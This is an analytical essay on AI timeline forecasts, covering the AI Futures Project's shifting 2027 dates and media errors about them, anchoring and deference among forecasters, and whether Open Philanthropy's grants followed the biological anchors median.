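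The business magazine Inc. made the worst errors. In *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, Sheridan (2026) wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. Nobody dies that month in the scenario, which was published in April 2025, so she may have confused the publication date with the date of the predicted event. She also wrote that Kokotajlo himself now forecast superintelligence for 2034, which seems to attribute that date to the wrong source. The correction criticizes Inc. only for implying confidence in 2027.

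AI Futures Project says the Daily Mirror made all three kinds of error: implying confidence, comparing the old mode with a run on median inputs, and mistaking Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view. The project says the Washington Post made the second and third errors and also compared the old mode directly with Kokotajlo's new medians.

The dates kept changing as other outlets copied them. On 7 January TechCentral.ie repeated the shift from 2027 to 2034 and said that one outcome of the scenario was human extinction "by the mid-2030s". The Guardian had written "mid-2030", which is about five years earlier.

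Comparing each forecaster's earlier and later dates for the same milestone gives much smaller changes. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved about three and a half, from 2031 to January 2035. The year each man considered most likely moved from around 2027 to 2028 or 2029. The 2034 date for superintelligence also differed from Lifland's own median, which he told AXRP was probably 2036.

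The authors accepted some of the blame. They said comparing a mode with a median was wrong but "tricky", because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They also acknowledged that other people had struggled to follow how their views had changed. They changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's inputs and added a paragraph on uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Their correction covers three kinds of summary date, two authors and several versions of the model. Reporters needed all of that information to get the story right, but in early January it wasn't available in one place.

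### The forecasts since publication

The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians unless otherwise noted. Brackets show the range from the 10% date to the 90% date, and dashes mark missing figures. "AGI" here means AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Automated Coder milestone, which replaced the superhuman coder, is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Lifland considers it slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

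| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | Superhuman coder | about end of 2027 | 2030 |
| Apr 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Jul–Aug 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| Nov 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Jan 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Jan 2026 | AGI | Dec 2030 | Jan 2035 |
| Apr 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Aug 2026 | Automated Coder | Nov 2027 (Jan 2027 to Apr 2030) | Jan 2030 (Jun 2027 to Oct 2070) |
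| Aug 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about end of 2028 | – |
| Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |
| Nov 2026 | AGI | 35–65% before 2028 (whole team) | 35–65% before 2028 (whole team) |

Most of these figures come from the authors' own updates. Lifland's April figure is from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), and FutureSearch also reports that both men moved their forecasts by roughly a year and a half.

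The forecast dates moved later through 2025 and then earlier again. Lifland added two years to his forecast in July 2025, partly in response to corrections in the timelines model. By April 2026, METR's task lengths were doubling every four months instead of the five and a half that the group had assumed, and new coding systems had impressed both men. FutureSearch also moved its date earlier, but only from 2032 to 2031.

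In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described the August changes as slight and judged that AI was now progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Brendan Halstead's median for an Automated Coder was January 2029, between the other two forecasters' medians. The three largely agreed about how soon the milestone could come, with 10% dates within five months of one another, but their 90% dates were in 2030, 2050 and 2070.

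They had also found a simpler way to forecast the date, based on how much faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies worked twice as fast with AI as without it, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19. At his doubling time of five months, that takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

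Small changes to the inputs move this date a long way. With the three and a half months from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date becomes November 2027. If programmers are only 1.04 times as fast today, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the gain starts at 0.04 and the date moves to spring 2030.

### "In 2027 After All"

On 10 November 2026, less than three months after its previous update, the group published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028.

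The main reason was a new estimate from METR, which judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Making every employee 1.7 times as productive would have a smaller effect, because progress also depends on computing power, which faster staff do not increase.

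They estimated that this acceleration put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August they had judged the world to be behind it, but that comparison covered the scenario's predictions more broadly, while November's covered only how much AI was accelerating AI research.

The team used the estimate in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027. The team also kept only the AI Futures Model simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and their median date was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the date later, because the speedup then had to be growing more slowly. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research automated by AI gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much faster AI made them gave mid-2028.

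These methods agree fairly well, but most rely on the METR estimate or on data from Anthropic, so an error in either would push several dates in the same direction. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. If 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, a range of 1.3 to 3 becomes roughly 1.2 to 2.4, and the low end is no higher than the factor the team used for May.

The result was unlikely under the forecasters' own model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 times by November. The forecasters took this mainly as a sign that the model was wrong and began looking for the fault, without reaching a firm conclusion. Someone who trusted the model more could reasonably suspect the estimate instead. The team said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent and that the modelling might contain errors, though they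 doubted any would overturn the main conclusions.

The full title of the update ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Ten months earlier, the group had complained that newspapers made it sound confident about 2027. "Looks like" is a hedge, but the title leaves out the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development down. This omission is especially important because the same post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and the forecast would no longer apply if companies and governments took that advice.

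"After all" also overstates how far the original forecast has returned. The 2025 scenario has superintelligence arriving by December 2027, while the new forecast is that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers sometime that year. The low end of the team's range leaves a 65% chance that even AGI, which is short of superintelligence, won't arrive by the end of 2027.

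## Do forecasters anchor on one another's medians?

The six forecasters who wrote the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update all moved to 2027. They had read the same METR estimate, so some agreement was to be expected, but they also work together and know one another's numbers. The dates alone can't show how much each forecaster influenced the others. The same problem affects AI timeline forecasts more widely, because many people who publish them read one another's work.

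### Who defers to whom

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a survey, suggested by Kokotajlo, about whose AI timelines they relied on. Each named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most, and could name themselves if they trusted their own "inside view". Clarke (2023) reported in *Deference on AI timelines* that respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra most, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third hardly changed these results.

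Clarke then grouped people whose opinions rest on similar arguments, putting Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report in one cluster. Christiano had helped with Cotra's report and Karnofsky based his probabilities largely on it, so a respondent who listed all three people had named something closer to one source than three. Respondents deferred less to Metaculus and the AI Impacts surveys than Clarke had expected.

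The respondents were volunteers, so they may not represent even the two forums. The survey did not ask how much weight they gave each person they deferred to, or why. Some may have claimed an inside view because it sounds more impressive. One commenter suggested describing the results as a list of the people respondents *claim* to defer to.

One respondent later said they had probably answered "inside view" when they were really confused and had intuitions picked up from the people around them. They said that even opinions that felt like their own were "very largely affected" by Cotra's 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's five or seven years, and that they would give those forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time. This is close to the definition of anchoring, though it is one person's account of their own thinking.

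In the post that advertised the survey, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke worried that everything people knew about timelines came from the same ten or so people. Listeners who took each repetition as a new opinion would become too confident. Suppose ten people each give a median that typically misses by ten years. Their average typically misses by about three years if their errors are independent, but by ten if they all copied one person. If they partly copied one another, so that any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average misses by about 7.4 years, slightly worse than the average of two independent forecasters.

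A commenter under that post recalled asking why more than a dozen people expected AI to gain a certain ability soon. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, who had heard it from others, and the original source was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI gained the ability about a year later. Everyone in the chain was relying on a single, though good, piece of evidence.

The most trusted forecasters also defer to others. Cotra later wrote that she deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and other engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, because they had much more hands-on experience with the best AI systems. In August 2025, Kokotajlo announced a median of the end of 2029 the day after discussing timelines with Greenblatt, whose reasoning he recommended. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are therefore not fully independent, because both partly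 reflect Greenblatt's views.

Greenblatt did have reasons of his own. He explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that very fast progress might by then have produced systems that could complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time. That had not happened, although the length of task that systems could complete was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024.

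### Two forecasters' histories

Lifland has reconstructed his past medians for AGI and the reasons for most of his revisions, which AI Futures Project published in January 2026.

| Date | Lifland's median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Probabilities close to Karnofsky's, and a suspicion that people in AI safety favour early dates |
| Jul 2022 | 2050 | Faster progress than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
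| Jan 2024 | 2038 | Probably systems such as GPT-4, and perhaps Cotra's 2022 revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | At least partly, time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| Dec 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the AI 2027 timelines model, and high scores on a test of AI research tasks |
| Apr 2025 | 2031 | Results from the two published variants of the model |

His median moved 29 years earlier. He credits ten of those years to test results alone and four to his team's model and another test. The remaining 15 came from two revisions in which other people's views played, or may have played, some part, and he says he no longer remembers exactly why he made either one. Revising because he accepted Cotra's arguments would not count as deference, since anyone can check an argument. It is harder to justify treating time spent around people with short timelines as evidence, unless those people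 gave him arguments he has since forgotten.

Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. Both dates are rough, since the first is a guess based on a 40% chance by 2040 and the second is for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. Between the two forecasts, OpenAI released GPT-3 and Cotra released her draft. He ran her model with his own inputs, so there is no sign that he anchored on her median of 2050. His median fell again in 2022, from 2029 to 2027, around the time he joined OpenAI. It is unclear from the history whether he learned something there or absorbed his colleagues' expectations.

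In February 2025 he moved his forecast a year later, to 2028, and credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. He added that he probably found it convincing because recent events, such as a slowdown in the gains from larger training runs, had already shaped his intuitions. Even a forecaster who records his reasons at the time may not know whether the argument or the news changed his mind.

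Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart in April 2025, after they had worked together for more than a year. Nearly all of the change was in Lifland's median. He may have drifted toward Kokotajlo's date, or the evidence may have favoured it. Their shared modelling work moved Lifland's median earlier and Kokotajlo's later, which could have happened either because both learned from the work or because each anchored on the other's median.

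### How to tell anchoring from good judgment

An experiment could separate anchoring from updating on the information in other forecasters' medians. A researcher would draw two years at random in front of a group of AI forecasters, such as 2035 and 2075. The researcher would ask half the group whether AGI will come before or after 2035, ask the other half the same question about 2075, and then ask everyone for a median. A random year carries no information about AGI, so a systematic gap between the two groups' medians would be anchoring. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, a 55-point gap between numbers spun on a wheel produced a 20-point gap between the answers. The same ratio would put the two groups of AI forecasters about 15 years apart, though people who have studied the question for years might move less.

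Excessive deference is harder to measure because another forecaster's number carries information. A commenter under Clarke's post proposed asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's, asking again, and comparing the new answer with the product of the two people's original odds. For example, a forecaster who gives AGI by 2036 a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4. If an expert gives 60%, or 3 to 2, the product is 3 to 8, so by this standard the forecaster should move to about 27%.

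This rule assumes that the two people have separate evidence. AI forecasters mostly study the same test results, so multiplying their odds would count some evidence twice. But a forecaster who thinks the expert is a better judge of that shared evidence might sensibly go all the way to 60%. How much a forecaster should defer depends on why they trust the expert, so experimenters would have to ask about that too.

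Published forecasts allow another test. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next year should raise it now, so revisions to the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date should not be predictable from earlier ones.

Suppose a forecaster is waiting for the result of an important AI project that has a one-in-four chance of success. Success would justify a 60% chance of AGI by 2036, and failure would justify 20%. The forecast before the result should therefore be 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. The table shows how three forecasters might move from there over the next two years if no other news arrives.

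| Forecaster | If the project succeeds | If the project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 30% → 60% → 60% | 30% → 20% → 20% |
| Stays too close to the old number | 30% → 45% → 60% | 30% → 25% → 20% |
| Overreacts | 30% → 75% → 60% | 30% → 15% → 20% |

A revision tends to be followed by another in the same direction when forecasters stay too close to the old number, and by a reversal when they overreact.

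The median date is a poor substitute for the probability in this test because it moves predictably later as years pass without AGI, even if the forecaster makes no mistake. A small change in probability can also shift the median by decades where the cumulative probability curve is flat.

Each year without AGI also lowers the probability that it arrives by a fixed date. If AGI always has a 6.7% chance of arriving in the next year, the probability that it arrives by a date ten years away is 50%, and this falls to 46% after one year without it. The 6.7% chance that AGI arrives during that year, which would raise the probability to 100%, offsets this fall on average. But AGI hasn't arrived yet, so waiting could explain a run of small downward revisions, though not a run of upward ones.

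Lifland raised his chance of AGI by 2036 five times in a row. It was a little over 10% in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022. His medians imply that it was still below 50% in January 2024, reached at least 50% by the middle of that year, and rose twice more by April 2025. This looks like slow updating. Yet a perfect forecaster would also have had several surprises in the same direction if AI really was advancing unusually fast, and Lifland's next two revisions moved his median later. A proper test would need many forecasters and many separate questions.

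The AI safety researcher Abram Demski describes a clearer failure in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Over several years, his median for superintelligence was decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after talking with Kokotajlo. Someone who already knows both men's arguments should hardly change his estimate after hearing one of them again, yet Demski's revisions were predictable from whom he had been talking with. He later settled on an early date, which he attributed partly to an argument in AI 2027, and he entered the debate to find out whether he could defend that date.

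### What crowds and economists can show

Psychologists can run the controlled experiments that AI forecasting lacks. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich questions about geography and crime statistics, and had them answer each one five times. Between rounds, some students saw none of the others' estimates, some saw the average, and some saw every estimate. Seeing other people's estimates narrowed the spread without making the group more accurate, and it made the students more confident.

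*The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) notes, however, that individuals benefited from social influence even in studies designed to show its dangers. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates, so the narrower spread can reduce members' average error even if the group's average becomes no more accurate.

Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040, and three forecasters say 2030, 2045 and 2060. Their average is 2045, with a squared error of 25. Their individual squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175, the sum of the group's squared error and the variance of 150 among the forecasts. If all three adopt 2045 after a discussion, the group's squared error stays at 25 and the average individual squared error falls from 175 to 25, but their agreement hides how uncertain they were. If they all adopt 2060 because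 the third forecaster is famous, the group's squared error rises to 400.

Results therefore depend on who influences whom. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, reproduced an earlier experiment with a simulation in which people's opinions drift at random and attract one another. Whether the attraction helped depended on how accurate and how varied the opinions were at the start. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reviews theory and experiments suggesting that a large group keeps its advantage only if no single member retains much influence as the group grows. Otherwise its estimate reflects the "wisdom of the few". This warning applies to Clarke's respondents, who deferred to Cotra far more than to most others.

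Professional economic forecasters publish numbers regularly and soon learn the outcome. In *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices* (2009), Sean Campbell and Steven Sharpe studied predictions of monthly American economic statistics. The average forecasts stayed too close to the figures from previous months, so part of each error was predictable. Bond traders seemed to know this, because interest rates responded mainly to the unpredictable part of the error.

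Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko tested forecast revisions in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), using a long-running survey of American professional forecasters. When the average inflation forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation later came in about 1.2 points above the new forecast, on average, so the group had moved less than half as far as it should have. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Pedro Bordalo and colleagues found that individual forecasters often overreacted to news even though their average reacted too slowly. This can happen because each forecaster sees only some of the news, and the average takes time to reflect all of it.

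So forecasters aren't necessarily anchoring on one another when their average moves slowly, and a narrow spread doesn't prove that their average has become worse. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) used the same American survey to test three popular explanations for the accuracy of groups, including one based on diversity, and found support for none of them.

The laboratory results establish that seeing other people's numbers can narrow a group's range and raise its confidence, and there is little reason to think AI forecasters are immune. But the studies don't establish how large the effect is among AI forecasters. Lorenz's students had minutes to answer questions they knew little about, and the researchers controlled what they saw, whereas AI forecasters spend years on one question and choose whom to read. The economic studies cover hundreds of forecasts with known outcomes, while forecasts of AGI's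 arrival can be checked against at most one outcome.

### A run of underestimates

Forecasters of AI progress get some feedback from shorter-term questions, and on several of these most people erred in the same direction, underestimating the pace of change. Todd recounts that in December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed that figure by July.

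Forecasters who all underestimate progress may have influenced one another, but a surprise can also lead independent forecasters to make the same error. Todd's explanation of his own errors doesn't involve other people. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

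Cotra made a similar mistake. In January 2026 the best AI system could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Within weeks a new model was measured at about 12 hours, though the measurement is noisy, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. Both forecasters stayed close to an old trend, a mistake they could have made without seeing anyone else's median.

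A review of 421 people's forecasts for 2025 found a possible case of anchoring on a supplied number. The survey listed the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, but according to Epoch AI, this relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, 3.4 times the listed figure, and actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Multiplying the correct starting figure by 3.4 gives only about $22 billion, so the outdated number accounts for less than half of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

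The same survey contains a case of overreaction. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was around 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and around 10% too high among those who answered after it. Different people answered at different times, so the change doesn't show how much any individual revised their forecast.

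Cotra came third in that contest, which gives people some reason to defer to her on AI progress. Forecasters' timelines were a worse guide to their accuracy, since respondents who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 test scores about as well as those who expected it later.

### Too late or too fast?

METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration on 5 November 2026, and many prominent forecasts changed within two weeks. Lifland and colleagues called it the biggest single reason for their revision. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) described a strong update toward shorter timelines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months.

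The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought many of these people were correcting an earlier failure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asked why they had needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. He also worried that some were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely supported its findings, but he changed his mind on 22 November. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that people were updating too quickly. He pointed out that METR had measured how fast AI was speeding up AI research, but had not shown that automated research would lead to superintelligence. Someone who expected a lack of data in other fields to stall progress had therefore learned nothing new about that obstacle. He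 also noted that Google DeepMind had caught up in public tests without a comparable acceleration.

His other objections concern what caused the acceleration. Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. If that power grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Greenblatt predicts 1.24 times the usual progress without additional help from AI. Tadepalli had originally explained METR's result by assuming that AI made each researcher seven times faster. That seemed modest compared with the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls. He now calculated that a company with a sevenfold gain would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was 40%, which implies a gain of only about 1.3 times.

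Tadepalli suspects that people give inflated answers when asked for multiples, since someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim to be "1,100% more" productive. A researcher could test this by randomly varying the wording.

Cotra had also written an explanation of METR's report. According to Tadepalli, both of them had used the staff polls and assumed that computing power for experiments was growing at its usual rate. A reader who saw two analyses reach similar conclusions might have taken the second as confirmation of the first, but an error in either shared input would have undermined both.

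Tadepalli also called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Uneven revisions can be correct. In the example above, a forecaster who updates correctly moves up 30 points after a success and down only 10 after a failure. The mistake would be to move on evidence for early dates while ignoring equally strong evidence for later ones. Some evidence for later dates appeared the same month. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's tests overstated by 33 to 41 times the length of real tasks AI could complete. Forecasters who moved to 2027 because of METR's report should be able to say how much later these data make their forecasts.

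If forecasters rely on one another's estimates, this could explain both slow and sudden revisions. Suppose new evidence justifies raising a probability from 30% to 60%, but each forecaster gives 70% of the weight to the group's previous average and 30% to their own reading of the evidence. The group's average moves to 39%, then 45%, then 50%. If a trusted organization then publishes a report that makes everyone expect the others to move, the average may rise the rest of the way to 60% at once. Independent forecasters could produce the same pattern if the evidence was weak at first and then became strong.

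Forecasters reaching the same probability is a better clue that they are influencing one another. If a report is three times as likely to appear in a world where AGI comes by 2028 as in one where it doesn't, it should triple everyone's odds. A forecaster who began at 10% would move to 25%, and one who began at 40% would move to 67%. If both ended at 50%, they would probably be responding to each other as well as to the report, unless the report settled the point on which they had disagreed.

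Forecasters disagreed in November 2026. Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI that could take over AI research in 2027 a little below 50%, while the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Tadepalli still thought superintelligence unlikely in 2027. The project's own range for the chance of AGI before 2028 was wide, from 35% to 65%.

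## Have median dates steered funding or government policy?

Forecasters can revise a median freely, but foundations and governments have to spend money or pass laws to act on one. A median date steers a funding or policy decision only if a different date would have led to a different decision. Showing this is much harder than showing that someone in power read or quoted a forecast.

The best-documented case is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which published the biological anchors report. In December 2025, critics, grantees and people who had worked with the foundation publicly debated whether the report's median of 2050 had guided its grants.

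### The accusation

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) asked better-informed people to check the facts behind his private criticism of Open Philanthropy. He believed that the foundation, and the effective altruism movement around it, had made two bad estimates: a median of 30 years or more until AGI, and a chance of 10% or less that AI would ruin humanity. In his view, these estimates effectively controlled the foundation's funding, and the foundation promoted them over saner ones.

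Yudkowsky's main evidence on timelines was Cotra's report. He also recalled foundation staff telling him in person that the foundation's view was represented by her report and one by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of ruin at about 5%. By his account, they said this outlook would determine the funding chances of his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

He said he would change his mind if someone showed that, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or a greater fear of ruin had power over substantial amounts of money, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind such views. He would not accept evidence that the foundation merely let staff disagree, and he was unimpressed by public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared these to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. While others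 shout for everyone to get to the lifeboats, the man announces that his expert analysis gives a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week.

The foundation's defenders disagreed with Yudkowsky most about that 10%. He treated it as cover for the median, whereas they said the foundation had based its grants on the 10% rather than the median.

### Who believed what

Several replies disputed the beliefs themselves. Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and leading figure in effective altruism, wrote that in 2017 his colleague Toby Ord had a median timeline of 15 years. Ord then shared results from an exercise he ran that year with well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each person drew a curve showing the probability of AGI by each date. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

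The median of these eight dates is 2034, and removing any one of them doesn't change it. The participants didn't see one another's curves during the exercise, so they couldn't have anchored on them then, though colleagues may have influenced one another beforehand. Ord's median was also 2034, or 17 years away, close to what MacAskill remembered.

MacAskill also recalled a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017, when a couple of leading AI safety researchers began arguing for five-year timelines. He said close advisers to the foundation's staff expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, and people around the foundation generally expected it sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report.

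In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant described a confidential 2018 talk hosted by people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. The hosts took short timelines seriously but asked for secrecy because they feared that openness would persuade others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

These replies are a good answer to the claim about Oxford but a weaker one on funding, since a private exercise at a research institute doesn't show who controlled a foundation's money. The 2018 story, if accurate, also helps explain how Yudkowsky could have formed his impression. When people keep their short timelines confidential and a report with a median of 2050 is online, outsiders will mostly see the later date.

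Another participant had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group that the foundation funded, and had some inside knowledge. This researcher largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of 2020: if forced to ascribe beliefs to the whole foundation, anyone would say a median of about 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin. But the foundation published three reports on timelines, and only Cotra's had a median of about 30 years. Tom Davidson wrote the other two, one giving a significantly later date and the other a significantly earlier one.

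Davidson's report with the earlier date appeared two months after ChatGPT, but someone who had helped build its model said that the basic version existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT came out. That makes it seem less likely that the foundation waited until short timelines were respectable. The report still doesn't meet Yudkowsky's test, because the foundation had not publicly endorsed it before ChatGPT's release.

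Others objected to how he used the median, including the reader who compared it to a life expectancy, which nobody would call a "doctrine of death in 2020". Their objections don't settle what the foundation did, because people can know that 2050 is a median and still plan as if little will happen before then.

Matthew Barnett noted in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum that Yudkowsky had also changed the milestone. Yudkowsky wrote about AGI, but Cotra was forecasting software that could make the world economy grow ten times faster, at 20% or 30% a year. Barnett's own median for such software was about 2045, so he did not think events had refuted her report.

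### The date in the foundation's own reasoning

The date in the foundation's reasons for funding AI work is 2036. Karnofsky wrote in a 2016 essay that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by then. He said that AI would probably have been one of the foundation's focus areas even if he hadn't believed this, but that the belief was important to giving it such high priority.

This is the dispute's clearest link between a forecast and a funding decision. Karnofsky forecast a minimum probability for an early date, and he published it four years before Cotra produced her median. Open Philanthropy still listed his essay in an October 2024 guide to its staff's writings on AI. In the same guide, the foundation says it has no "institutional view" on AI and that its program staff often disagree.

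The most direct reply to Yudkowsky came from a LessWrong participant, apparently the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who cited the 2016 essay. He thought most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks higher than 10%. Many staff believed they could do more good if AI came early, so they concentrated on that possibility even if they thought it less likely. He argued that the foundation would have made very different grants if it had done whatever was best for AI arriving in more than 30 years.

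Two forecasts with the same median can favor different grants. Suppose one kind of grant helps only if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and another helps only if it arrives later. Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of 2050 and gave a 15% chance of arrival by 2036. Under that forecast, the first kind is the better buy if the good it does when AI arrives early is more than 85 ÷ 15, or about 5.7, times the good the second does when AI arrives late. Under her 2022 forecast, which gave a 35% chance by 2036, that threshold falls to about 1.9. Under a forecast with a 2050 median but only a 5% chance by 2036, it would be 19.

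This calculation doesn't use the median, which supports Shlegeris. But the forecast still matters, because more grants aimed at an early arrival would have been worth making if the foundation's staff had put the chance by 2036 at 40% instead of 15%. So Yudkowsky could be right that a forecast with too little probability in the early years held back some of the money, even if he is wrong that a median controlled it. The foundation would then have spent too little on early arrival even if the replies about staff priorities were all true.

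The person who oversaw the foundation's AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, gave a similar defence. He said he had spent significant time asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He had thought a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty of reason to act urgently. He admitted that his forecast had aged badly, since he now thinks AGI is more likely than not by about 2031, and said Kokotajlo had been closer to the truth.

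He denied that a bad forecast proves bad decisions. A trader can make good decisions about whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge the risk without working out a full probability distribution for its price. He also thought the foundation would often have done worse by following the people with the shortest timelines. As he remembered it, many of them wanted more money for research on aligning AI and less effort on policy, and some wanted the foundation to give money away as fast as possible.

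His earlier writing is consistent with this. In an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, which Cowen published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky noted that people could run the biological anchors analysis in many ways. He recommended starting with the broad picture instead of the experts' arguments over details. Also in 2022, he wrote an essay on how to align transformative AI if a company expected to build it within a year.

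A foundation that expects advanced AI soon should spend sooner, so a median date could influence its rules for timing grants. In a post on dividing up its capital, Open Philanthropy said it would stop using a single benchmark for giving now or later. It would instead put its money into separate buckets for different worldviews, each with its own standard for judging grants. These rules concern values and assumptions in general and don't specify a year. The width of the range of possible dates affected the foundation's AI grants more than the midpoint did. Open Philanthropy has said that it doesn't know how large the risks from AI are, which are the most worrying, or when the worst might arrive. It gave this uncertainty as the reason most of its AI funding had gone to training people and basic research instead of advocacy for particular measures.

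Nobody in the exchange named a grant that the foundation made, refused or postponed because of the year 2050. The closest example was a grant to MIRI. According to one participant, the foundation wrote in its report on the grant that it could have given anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lower figure because of the signal it would send. If so, the size of the grant depended on reputation rather than a timeline. But the defenders didn't go through the grants individually either. Most of their evidence is what people remember about their own or their colleagues' motives, and several of them have a reputation at stake.

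### Pleasing the funder

A published date could also have had an indirect effect. Yudkowsky argued that researchers know who pays them and drift toward what they think the funder believes, while the funder tends to pick people who already agree. He pointed to the foundation's prize contest for challenges to its views on AI. He said all the money went to entries arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, which he considered the wrong direction.

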